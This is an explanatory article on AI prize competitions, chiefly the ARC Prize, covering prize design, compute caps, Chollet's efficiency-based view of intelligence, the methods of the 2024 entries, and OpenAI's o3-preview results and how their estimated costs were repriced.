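# Prizes and Grand Challenges Set for AI Systems: The ARC Prize, the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize and CASP

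## What an AI prize fixes and what it leaves open

An AI prize is a prize or public challenge in which an AI system, not a person, has to solve the problems. The organiser announces the type of problem and how answers will be scored, keeps the test problems hidden, and rewards the systems that score best or reach a stated score. The ARC Prize does this for abstract visual puzzles, the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize for competition mathematics, and the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, for security flaws in software. CASP, a recurring test of protein structure prediction, offers no money but otherwise works similarly.

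These contests are a form of inducement prize, an older kind of prize that a sponsor announces in advance for a feat nobody has yet managed. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020), distinguishes inducement prizes from recognition prizes such as the Nobel, which honour past work and set no specific goal. Napoleon's government offered 12,000 francs for a better way to preserve food, and in 1809 paid Nicolas François Appert for heating and sealing it in airtight jars, on condition that he publish the method. In 1919 the businessman Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh won the prize in 1927.

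A prize sponsor pays only for success. Under a grant or contract, as the US General Services Administration explains in *Prize competitions*, an agency picks one organisation and pays it as the work goes along. Under a prize, the agency pays the winners afterwards and sets fewer rules about how they do the work. The entrants therefore bear the cost of trying. US officials count this as an advantage, since it shifts risk away from the government and draws in private investment. But it also means that offering a $1 million prize does not determine how much the entrants spend. Together they may spend far less than that, or many times more.

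An ordinary benchmark consists of problems with known answers and a scoring rule, and anyone can run any system on it, at any time and at any expense. An AI prize adds a deadline, rules on which entries qualify, and prize money or at least a public ranking. The same problems can be used for both. In 2025 the ARC Prize foundation ran a competition on its ARC-AGI-2 benchmark that limited computing and barred internet access. It also kept an open leaderboard with neither restriction, but scores there did not count towards the prize.

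### Training a model and running it

Most entries now have a neural network at their core, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training happens before the contest and can take months. A computer repeatedly shows the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly. Running the model at the test means using those weights to answer questions, normally without changing them.

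A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word, and companies that rent out models usually charge by the token. To write each token, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software then typically picks one at random according to those probabilities. This process, called sampling, means the same question can produce a different answer each time.

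Entrants can raise a model's score without improving the model by using more test-time compute, meaning computing used while answering. Suppose a model solves a certain puzzle once in twenty tries, and the entrant has a reliable way to recognise a right answer. One try succeeds 5% of the time, but a hundred independent tries include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is over 99%. Test-time training goes further by updating the system's weights on the few worked examples in each problem before the system answers it.

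This work is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, and because processors differ a lot in speed, comparisons are fair only between chips of the same type. For a finished system, it is often more convenient to use cost per task, which is the price of the run divided by the number of test problems. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost per task against score because the organisers regard efficiency as part of intelligence.

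A model also needs a harness, the software around it that feeds it the problem, stores its memory and passes on its actions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), Greg Kamradt describes the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The same model can score differently with a different harness.

### Four places for a limit

An organiser can put a limit on the target, the run, the development work or the entrant.

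The main award often requires reaching a score fixed in advance. The 2024 ARC Prize offered $600,000 for passing 85%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the ARC puzzles. Other contests pay by rank, whatever the best score, or for beating a record. Some combine these approaches. The 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set aside $150,000 for reaching 85% and $275,000 for progress prizes, from $75,000 for first place down to $15,000 for eighth. A further $275,000, called the Grand Prize, was for the best written account of a solution.

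A target means little if entrants have already seen the problems, so organisers hide the test set. ARC Prize has two hidden sets, one semi-private and one private. The organisers have tested outside companies' models on the semi-private set through those companies' interfaces, which meant sending the problems outside their own machines. They have not done this with the private set. In 2025 the public standings during the contest were based on the semi-private set, and the final ranking was based on the private one.

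A run-time budget caps the hardware, hours or money that the finished system may use on the test problems. In 2025 the ARC organisers tied the main award to a cost of about $2.50 a task. Entries run on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, with no internet connection. They therefore cannot call a commercial model such as GPT or Claude, and everything they need has to fit on the contest machine.

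Development resources are whatever the entrant uses before that run, including training compute, data, staff time and trial submissions. Organisers seldom cap them and probably could not do so reliably, because the work happens over months on computers they do not control and often starts from a model that somebody else trained for another purpose.

Rules on entrants determine who may win and what a winner must hand over. US federal prizes, for example, are open only to citizens, permanent residents and companies based in the country. An openness rule makes publication a condition of payment, as it was for Appert's jars. Openness can apply to a model's weights or to its code. A model has open weights if anyone can download the trained numbers and run them. Open source means that anyone may read, change and reuse the program, and stricter definitions also require the release of the training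 code and information about the data. Someone with only the weights can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

For 2026, the ARC Prize required entrants to release their own code and methods under a licence that gives up nearly all rights, but it accepted third-party components under ordinary open-source licences. Entrants had to publish before they received their official private scores, so a team could not see its score and then decide to keep a valuable method secret. The general rules do not require entrants to report what their method cost to develop.

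### An invented entry

An imaginary contest shows how much a run-time budget can leave out. It has 120 hidden puzzles, and each entry gets four GPUs for twelve hours, or 48 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $96, or 80 cents a puzzle. One team enters a small model after the following preparation.

| Before the test | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two million practice puzzles, written by a larger model | 10 billion tokens at $2 per million | $20,000 |
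| Final training run | 50,000 GPU-hours | $100,000 |
| Earlier training runs, since discarded | 100,000 GPU-hours | $200,000 |
| Three engineers for eight months | $15,000 a month each | $360,000 |
| Total | | $680,000 |

The team has spent about 7,000 times the price of the run without breaking any rules. The practice puzzles are synthetic data, which are training examples that programs or models make, in this case to imitate the test's format. If the organiser halves the run-time budget, the team saves $48 but may well spend more on development, because it has to fit the same skill into a smaller or faster model.

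Now suppose a rival gets the same score without training anything, by asking a large commercial model for 1,000 attempts at each puzzle. At 20,000 tokens an attempt and $10 per million tokens, each attempt costs 20 cents, each puzzle $200 and the whole test $24,000. The rival has spent about a twenty-eighth of what the first team spent, but the budget excludes it because its cost per task is 250 times the permitted amount. Some company had to train the commercial model, probably at enormous expense, but it did so for all its customers, and the first team's small model most likely began as a free download that somebody else had paid for. A run-time budget therefore favours entries that spend their money before the test, even if they cost more overall.

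A prize entry can be cheap to run but depend on a large amount of synthetic data. The top entry of the 2025 ARC Prize cost $0.20 a task to run, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Vahdati and colleagues note that the winners that year needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples.

### Chollet's case for limits

The best-known argument for limits of this kind comes from François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles while working at Google. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task shows little about a system's intelligence if its builders could produce that skill just by adding training data or built-in knowledge.

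Builders can give a program skill through prior knowledge, by writing what they know into it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and researchers learned how to build a chess program, but neither the program nor that knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games. Builders can also give a program skill through practice. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations, each with a good action. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar stored one and repeats its action. The program's ability to generalise is slight and never improves. Yet with unlimited practice data it can master any video game, because it eventually stores so many situations that one is always similar enough to the new one.

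Chollet saw something similar in OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its opening to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet's alternative is to measure how efficiently a system turns information into new skill. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

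and the measure averages this over many tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty expresses how far the test departs from what the system and its developers could prepare for. If two systems reach the same skill at the same difficulty, and one needed four times as much information to get there, it earns a quarter of the credit. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, since they depend on the length of the shortest possible program for a task. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. A good test, on this view, has tasks that its entrants' developers have never seen, and avoids tasks for which anyone can generate fresh data at will. It should be impossible to practise for.

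This is mostly not an argument for run-time budgets, because priors and experience enter largely during development, when organisers seldom set a limit. Chollet left computing out of the main definition and listed computational efficiency, in training and in running, as a possible refinement alongside time and energy. A cap on the run does stop an entrant from raising its score by making a huge number of attempts. The main protection against raising it through practice is a hidden test set of unfamiliar puzzles. Synthetic data weakens that protection, because a team that can generate two million similar puzzles can practise on those. How much the practice helps depends on how much the hidden puzzles differ from the synthetic ones.

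The argument does not apply to every prize. Chollet accepted that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. A biologist who needs the shape of a protein has no reason to care how much training the predictor had. Targeted engineering, which raises the score on one test without an equal gain elsewhere, is therefore a serious defect in an ARC entry but perhaps a harmless one in CASP, as long as the test resembles the real job. However, Chollet observed that winning models on Kaggle are often too specialised to use on the real-world version of their problem.

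### Does a fixed target end effort or attract it?

A threshold might tell people when to stop. The economist Herbert Simon called this way of choosing "satisficing". *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) defines it as searching for an option that meets an aspiration level, without optimising. In his Nobel lecture (1978), Simon described the search as ending as soon as such an option is found. Someone who has decided to sell a house for $300,000 takes the first offer at that price, and never finds out whether the next buyer would have paid $320,000. A team that satisfices would reach 85%, collect the award and not try to score higher.

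Whether a team keeps improving its system after passing the threshold depends partly on the prize. Payments by rank give it a reason to, since a rival may have passed the threshold too. Simon noted that aspiration levels rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. Organisers also revise their targets. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by the time of the December 2026 results, and the foundation was already working on a harder test.

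A target could also attract effort for its own sake. Simon's lecture describes how people replace goals too vague to act on with tangible subgoals whose achievement they can observe and measure. They can then end up pursuing the subgoal instead of the original goal. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, Simon had watched two sets of officials quarrel over a playground budget, one judging it by the upkeep of the grounds and the other by the supervision of the children, with no common measure. A score of 85% on a hidden test set is a tangible substitute for the vague goal of progress towards general intelligence. Once money and reputation depend on that score, and with no cap on development spending, entrants may put in far more staff, computing and synthetic data than the prize money would repay, much of it useful only for that test.

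Both effects could occur in the same contest, with the prize increasing effort below the threshold and reducing it above. Establishing whether these effects occurred requires more than a winning score. It requires evidence of what entrants spent, what they built, and whether they continued after the target was met.

The contests below differ widely in the limits they use. The purses are the advertised sums, not the amounts paid out. ARC Prize's *Competitions* page lists total purses for the ARC contests of $1 million in each of 2024 and 2025 and $2 million in 2026, when a third track rewarded papers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* gives the target for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions.

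| Contest | Year | Target | Purse | Run-time budget | Openness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | 85% | $1 million, with $600,000 for the threshold | Kaggle time and hardware limits, no internet | Publish the solution |
| ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 85% | $1 million | About $2.50 a task, no internet | Publish before seeing the final score |
| ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-2 | 2026 | 85% | $700,000, with $150,000 for the threshold | Kaggle limits, no internet | Publish before the official private score |
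| ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | 100% | $850,000, with $700,000 for the threshold | Kaggle limits, no internet | Publish before the official private score |
| AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize | From 2023 | Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | $10 million, with $5 million for the main award | Kaggle limits in the progress rounds | Share the model publicly |
| CASP | From 1994, every two years | Ranking by accuracy, no threshold | None | No cap on computing, but a deadline for each protein | No duty to publish code |
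| Hutter Prize | From 2006, enlarged in 2020 | Compress a fixed Wikipedia extract at least 1% better than the record | €500,000 | About 50 hours on one processor core | Publish the source code |
| DARPA AI Cyber Challenge | 2023–2025 | Ranking by software flaws found and repaired | $29.5 million | Fixed allowances for cloud computing and model use | Finalists publish their systems |

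## ARC Prize 2024: an 85% target under a compute cap

The first ARC Prize ran from 11 June to 10 November 2024. Chollet organised it with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, who put in $1 million of his own money. They used the puzzles Chollet had published in 2019, now known as ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a 2020 Kaggle contest on the same puzzles, with $20,000 in prizes, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private set.

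### One puzzle, and who could see the rest

Each puzzle consists of coloured grids of at most 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. Examples, usually two to six, each show an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) includes an easy puzzle. In its examples, every red cell gains four yellow cells at its corners, every blue cell gains four orange cells along its sides, and cyan and magenta cells stay as they are. Suppose the new input is a black 9-by-9 grid with a red cell in row 3, column 3, a blue cell in row 6, column 7, and a cyan cell in row 8, column 2. The solver should copy the grid, then paint yellow the four cells where rows 2 and 4 cross columns 2 and 4, and paint orange the cells directly above, below, left and right of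 the blue cell. The cyan cell gains nothing. The solver gets two attempts to get all 81 cells right, with no partial credit. The next puzzle has a different rule, so knowing this one doesn't help.

Chollet released 400 easier puzzles for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation, and kept another 100 private. The organisers added a semi-private set of 100 in 2024. Scores tend to be higher on the public puzzles. The program that won in 2020 solved 39% of the public evaluation set but only 17% of the semi-private one, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. The organisers did not know whether the public puzzles were simply easier or whether solvers had been fitted to them. Commercial models had probably been trained on some of the answers, since the public solutions are published on GitHub.

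### The rules

The organisers offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private set. Another $125,000 went to the top scores and best papers, whether or not anyone reached the target. The rest of the money paid for events, improvements to the benchmark and a second leaderboard.

The day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) called the 85% figure "somewhat arbitrary". Knoop admitted that the organisers had wrongly presented it as average human performance on the evaluation puzzles, when published studies had tested people only on the easier training puzzles. The organisers had considered a goal as high as 95% or 100%, but chose 85% to allow for flaws in the test. That target turned out to be well above the average person's score. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, cite a study in which the average participant solved 60.2% of the public evaluation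 puzzles, although at least one participant solved 97.8% of them.

An entry could run on Kaggle for up to 12 hours, or about seven minutes for each of 100 puzzles. It ran on a single P100, a graphics processor that was already eight years old. *The LLM ARChitect*, the winning team's first paper, instead lists the hardware as two T4 processors, with a memory limit of 16 gigabytes. Entrants in the previous contest had only five hours on a weaker processor, and the best system used all of that time to score 34%.

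The organisers defended the cap by citing Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Without a limit, they argued, anyone with a data centre could solve the puzzles by trying every combination of basic operations. They also conceded that Kaggle's costs imposed a limit and that they had to choose a starting point.

The ban on internet access was meant to prevent cheating and keep the private puzzles from leaking. It ruled out commercial models, but entrants could still use downloadable ones such as Meta's Llama 3.

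To claim any prize money, a team had to put its code and methods in the public domain. If a team passed 85% but kept its method secret, the contest would continue until someone else reproduced the result openly. ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) set the deadline for publishing at 24 November, two weeks after entries closed. By then the leading teams had seen their scores on a public leaderboard for months, so they could weigh the prize money against the value of keeping their methods secret.

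### A second leaderboard for commercial models

The second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, paid no prizes. Entrants could use the internet and any commercial model, and spend up to $10,000 on a run. Berman writes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub* that this allowance covered 500 puzzles, or $20 each. Entrants still had to publish their code. If an entry beat the record by at least one percentage point, the organisers would refund up to $2,500 of the cost of checking it. They hoped the gap between this refund and the $10,000 limit would encourage people to write cheaper programs.

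The $10,000 limit is still in force, and ARC Prize's current testing policy sets no limit on the computing or money spent on training the underlying models beforehand.

### What Chollet and Knoop wanted

ARC Prize announced on its homepage, "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." The organisers define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve open-ended problems. They complained that the field had put most of its effort into ever larger language models, which they considered a dead end, and that commercial pressure had led the main laboratories to stop publishing.

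The contest was meant to counter both. Language models did badly at the puzzles (GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set), so a winning team would need a different approach, and the openness rule would make that approach public. When critics objected that $1 million was tiny compared with the value of AGI, Knoop replied that the money was meant to attract attention, and that a small amount could attract a lot.

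### The result

No team came near 85%. ARC Prize (2024) announced the winners in December and reported 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries. The best score on the private set had risen from 33% to 55.5% in five months. MindsAI achieved that score but chose not to publish, so it could not win. The ARChitects won first place and $25,000 with a score of 53.5%. The awards for scores and papers totaled $137,500, and the $600,000 grand prize was not awarded.

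| Entry | Score | Hidden set | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | Private | Test-time training |
| The ARChitects | 53.5% | Private | Test-time training |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | Private | Test-time training |
| Jeremy Berman | 53.6% | Semi-private | Program search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| MIT and Cornell | 47.5% | Semi-private | Test-time training and program search |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 43% | Semi-private | Program search with GPT-4o |
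| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unaided | 14% | Semi-private | One direct answer |

MindsAI gave up a prize of $25,000, a small sum for a company that hopes to build on its method. The organisers acknowledged that the incentive they offered for publishing was "not quite compatible" with well-funded startups. Two of the team's three members, Cole and Osman, did describe the method in 2025, when the team was already part of a company called Tufa Labs. They give their best 2024 score as 58% and don't explain why it differs from the official figure.

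### Test-time training, step by step

Test-time training turns the few solved examples that come with a hidden puzzle into practice puzzles. If there are three examples, the software treats one as a question with a known answer and keeps the other two as examples. Doing this with each in turn gives three practice puzzles. The software then rotates or mirrors the grids, swaps colours and shuffles the order of the examples. A puzzle in which red cells gain yellow corners might become one in which green cells gain pink corners, which is just as good for practice. A square grid has eight rotations and reflections, so three practice puzzles become 24 before any recolouring.

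The model trains briefly on this material and then answers the real question. Cole and Osman explain the benefit with a puzzle whose answer is the colour of the only line that crosses no other. A model may decide too early that the answer is the colour of the thinnest line, because that rule fits the first examples it processes. If the rule leads to a wrong answer on a practice question, training adjusts the model's weights away from it.

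In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) used test-time training to raise a small language model's score from 5% to 29% on a sample of 80 public puzzles. When they left out the flips and colour swaps, the model solved 55% fewer puzzles. Cole and Osman report similar gains on the private set. Their model solved 5% of the puzzles unaided, 13% when they had it answer several rotated versions of each puzzle and chose the final answer by vote, and 39% when they added test-time training.

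The ARChitects began with a free model of eight billion weights. At two bytes per weight, it would have filled all 16 gigabytes of memory, so they stored each weight in four bits, which takes about 4 gigabytes. They cut its vocabulary from over 120,000 tokens to 64, so that each grid cell became one token. Before the contest, they trained it on new examples of the 400 public training puzzles, made by a program that can generate any number of them. Test-time training then took about 51 seconds per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

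The rest of the method deals with choosing an answer. The model writes a grid one cell at a time and assigns a probability to each possible colour. The ARChitects' software continues every partial grid whose cell probabilities multiply to more than 9% and drops the others. For example, it drops a partial grid whose cells so far have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.15, because their product is 0.0675. Since the probabilities of all complete grids add up to 1, no more than eleven can exceed 9% for any one view of the puzzle. The software repeats the search on 16 rotated, mirrored and recoloured views and finds nine distinct candidates on average.

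It then asks the model how probable each candidate is in each of 16 views, and multiplies the results:

score(candidate) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P₁₆

Multiplying a candidate answer's scores across views gives a low result if even one score is very low. For example, if candidate A scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 across four views and candidate B scores 0.3 on each, A has the higher average (0.38 against 0.30) but B has the higher product (0.0081 against 0.00125). The right answer should stay plausible however the software turns the grid, so B is more likely to be right. In tests on the public evaluation set, choosing by product solved 71.6% of the puzzles, compared with 66.6% for choosing by average.

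Franzen and colleagues measured the effect of each step on the same set. The model solved 18.3% of the puzzles after its initial training and 44.5% with test-time training. Answering 16 views of each puzzle raised the score to 62.5%, scoring by product raised it to 67.6%, and the branch search raised it to 71.6%. None of these steps uses a larger model. The finished system took about three minutes per puzzle and cost about two cents.

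### Program search, step by step

In program search, the system looks for a short program that turns each example input into its output, then runs it on the new input. The 2020 winner tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Most entrants worked this way for the next three years.

By 2024 language models could write the programs. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes Berman's entry, which asks Claude 3.5 Sonnet for many Python functions and runs each one on the puzzle's examples. It keeps the functions that come closest to the correct outputs, shows them to the model and asks for improved versions. It repeats this cycle, generating up to 500 functions per puzzle. It keeps some variety among the functions it selects, because otherwise they may all build on the same wrong idea. Claude solved 14% of the semi-private puzzles when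 it answered directly and 53.6% with this method.

Programs have the advantage that the system can check them against the examples, where a wrong one usually fails at least once. A wrong grid for a new input is harder to detect because it looks much like a right one. But writing code for a rule is often harder than drawing its result, and some programs fit every example and still get the new input wrong. The two methods also tend to solve different puzzles. The Cornell group that won the $50,000 first prize for papers trained the same kind of model to do each. Franzen and colleagues give the group's results as 38% for writing programs, 43% for drawing the answer directly, and about 57% for the two combined.

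ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the cost of Berman's entry as $2,900 and Greenblatt's as $40,000. Greenblatt's cost was four times the spending limit, perhaps because his result dates from the first week of the contest, when the public leaderboard was still being tested.

### 81% from many cheap entries

In December 2024 the organisers reported that a large ensemble, which pooled the answers of many low-compute Kaggle entries, could score 81% on the private set, four points short of the target. No single entry in the ensemble had scored above 56%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) cited the result as a sign that ARC-AGI-1 was close to losing its usefulness as a test.

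That seems right, but it fits poorly with the organisers' claim earlier that month that the test's survival was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Its survival was evidence that no single entry could solve the test in 12 hours on an old processor. Some small model or low-compute search could solve most of the puzzles. In 2020, the teams had together already solved 49% of the private set, all using some form of brute-force search.

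If the five prize-winning entries had failed independently, the chance that all five would miss a given puzzle would have been 0.465 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 7%, and between them they would have solved 93%. A larger group pooled in an ensemble solved only 81%, so either the systems tended to fail on the same puzzles or the ensemble did not always pick the right answer from the candidates.

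The 81% may also be somewhat inflated. The 100 puzzles in the private set had not changed since 2019, and teams learned a little about them from every scored entry. Teams then kept whatever raised their score. The organisers listed this as a flaw.

### What the cap changed

The compute cap strongly influenced the methods entrants used. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes the typical successful entry of 2024 as a model of at most a few billion weights, trained on ARC puzzles and then adapted to the hidden puzzles on the contest machine. Searches like Berman's, which made hundreds of calls to a commercial model for each puzzle, were ineligible.

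It is much less clear that the cap held scores down. The organisers put the computing available on ARC-AGI-Pub at about a thousand times what Kaggle allowed, yet the best published results were almost identical, at 53.6% and 53.5%. The comparison is rough because the two leaderboards used different hidden sets, and ARC-AGI-Pub offered no prize money, so it probably attracted less work. Still, if computing had been the main obstacle for the methods of that summer, a thousandfold difference should have produced a larger gap in scores.

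The cap also did not limit the computing teams used before the run. The ARChitects' initial training took 98 hours on an H100, a far faster processor than the one on the contest machine. The cloud company Lambda, where one of them worked, also gave them a server with eight H100s to try ideas quickly, and they called this support instrumental in winning. MindsAI had free use of Google's specialised chips. These resources were modest by the standards of a large laboratory, but more than a student with a laptop had.

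Much of this work applied only to ARC. A model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens is of little use for anything except grids. The ARChitects' system did solve 73% of a different collection of ARC-like puzzles without any adjustment, but a version of it needed further training on 128,000 Sudokus to solve 53% of unseen ones. Test-time training seems to be more general. Akyürek and colleagues also tried it on varied language and reasoning tasks, where it raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%, a far smaller gain than on ARC.

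It is doubtful that the prize produced the new ideas its founders wanted. MindsAI had already used an early version of test-time training to win a smaller ARC contest in 2023. The organisers said that the mood in the field had changed in 2024, "in part catalyzed by ARC Prize", and pointed to Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof and OpenAI's o1. AlphaProof appeared in July, a month after the contest opened, so the prize can hardly have prompted it. The prize did spread a good method quickly. The openness rule made the ARChitects' code available to everyone, and the winners of the following year's contest, on the harder ARC-AGI-2, built their entry on it.

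The rules also excluded the systems many people most wanted to see tested. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Francois Chollet inadvertently limits his claim on ARC-AGI*, objected that the contest measured what open-source developers could do and could not show whether any AI was general. One reply was that the private puzzles can be kept secret only if systems run without internet access. Both points are fair. The prize still drew effort from companies that did not want to publish. The organisers knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their plans to work on ARC, and had heard from several large laboratories with internal projects. On 20 December 2024 the organisers and OpenAI announced that OpenAI's new model o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% in a far more expensive run outside the limits.

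## OpenAI's o3 results outside the compute limits, December 2024

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The version that produced the December 2024 results never went on sale. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) calls it o3-preview, to distinguish it from the o3 that OpenAI released the following April. The ARC Prize organisers presented the results at an OpenAI product announcement, at the company's invitation, 40 days after the 2024 contest closed.

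### Six attempts and 1,024 attempts

The organisers tested o3-preview on the 100 semi-private puzzles and the 400 public evaluation puzzles. OpenAI chose the two settings, one in which the model made six independent attempts at each puzzle and one in which it made 1,024. ARC Prize published the following results.

| Puzzles | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
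| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | Not given |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | Not given |

In both semi-private runs, each attempt took about 56,000 tokens (33.5 million ÷ 600, and 5.7 billion ÷ 102,400). The larger run therefore repeated the same procedure about 170 times as often, rather than giving the model longer chains of thought. The organisers put the increase in computing at 172 times. In a thread, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) puts each attempt at about 137 pages of text. At 1,024 attempts, that is 43 million words per puzzle, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

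OpenAI did not explain how it got from 1,024 attempts to one answer. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took the method to be a majority vote, in which the software submits the most common grid. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, reached the same conclusion in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024).

Voting over more attempts helps only when the right grid is the model's most common answer. Suppose the model draws the right grid in 40% of its attempts, one particular wrong grid in 30%, and a different grid each time in the rest. Six attempts produce on average 2.4 right grids and 1.8 copies of the wrong one, so the wrong grid often ties or wins. With 1,024 attempts, the averages are about 410 and 307, and the right grid wins almost every time. If the percentages for those two grids are swapped, more attempts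 make the vote more likely to pick the wrong grid.

On the semi-private set, using 172 times as much computing raised o3's score by 11.8 percentage points, an average of about 1.6 points per doubling. The share of unsolved puzzles fell by roughly half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. On the public set, the score rose by 8.7 points, and about 9% of the puzzles remained unsolved, including some that people find very easy.

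The larger run passed 85% with a score of 87.5%, but on only 100 puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for that score is about 81% to 94%, so the same system could easily have scored below 85% on another hundred puzzles of equal difficulty. Mitchell raised the general problem of the small sample at the time and asked for a larger hidden test set.

### Why 87.5% won nothing

The $600,000 was for an offline, openly published entry scored on the private set. o3-preview ran only on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI published neither its code nor its weights. Entries had also already closed, and a system that needs 57 million tokens per puzzle would have been very unlikely to finish within Kaggle's twelve-hour limit.

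That left ARC-AGI-Pub, a leaderboard that offered no prize money and had a $10,000 compute limit. The organisers gave the smaller run first place there. The larger run did not qualify because it was far over the limit.

OpenAI had nothing to gain from the prize money, so the contest's cap on computing did not restrain it. At ARC Prize's current price estimate, the computing for the four runs would have cost a customer about $1.2 million in total, more than the contest's entire purse. OpenAI's own costs were probably lower. The company presumably wanted the publicity of reaching a target that nobody had reached in five years of trying.

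### A cost that depended on a price list

o3-preview had no price, since OpenAI never sold it. To estimate the cost, the organisers multiplied the number of tokens by the price of some other OpenAI model, and they have changed the model twice.

In December 2024 ARC Prize estimated the cost of the smaller public run at $6,677, or $60 per million tokens, which was the price of o1, o3's predecessor. On 24 March 2025 the organisers switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, because it seemed odd to assume that o3 would cost a tenth as much as an inferior model. This raised the estimate for the larger run tenfold. *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported an increase from about $3,000 to about $30,000 a task. On 10 December 2025 the organisers switched again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro, which lowered the estimate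 for the larger run to $4,560 a task.

The table shows the cost of the tokens for the semi-private set at each price. The published figures of $3,000 and $30,000 are these costs, rounded.

| Price per million tokens | In use from | Smaller run, total | Smaller run, per task | Larger run, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (o1) | December 2024 | $2,010 | $20 | $3,420 |
| $600 (o1-pro) | March 2025 | $20,100 | $201 | $34,200 |
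| $80 (o3-pro) | December 2025 | $2,680 | $27 | $4,560 |

The larger run exceeded the $10,000 limit at all of these prices. The smaller run met the limit at $60 and $80 per million tokens but cost twice the limit at $600. It would have reached the limit at about $299. For almost nine months, the organisers' estimate implied that the first-place system had been too expensive to qualify, but they kept it on their chart at $200 a task.

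It is also unclear what the limit should cover. The original $10,000 limit covered all 500 public and semi-private puzzles, on which the six-attempt runs used 144.5 million tokens. Those tokens cost $8,670 at the December 2024 price, which is within the limit, but $11,560 at today's price, which exceeds it. The current rule on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* is looser, requiring only that a system cost less than $10,000 to run.

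ARC Prize's cost table wrongly lists the smaller public run at $66,772, or $167 a task. The run used 111 million tokens, which cost $8,880, or $22 a task, at the o3-pro price of $80 per million. The organisers seem to have missed this row when they switched from o1-pro to o3-pro pricing.

The repricing did not change the amount of computing used. A dollar limit on an unreleased model depends on how the company prices its other products, and in this case those prices varied by a factor of ten. Kaggle's limit avoids this problem because it counts hours on a particular machine. A dollar limit would also avoid it if entrants paid real bills.

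### Training on the public puzzles

The organisers marked o3-preview as "tuned" on their chart. OpenAI had told them that it trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 easier puzzles, but gave no further details. OpenAI employees later said that these puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that nobody had separately tuned the finished model on ARC.

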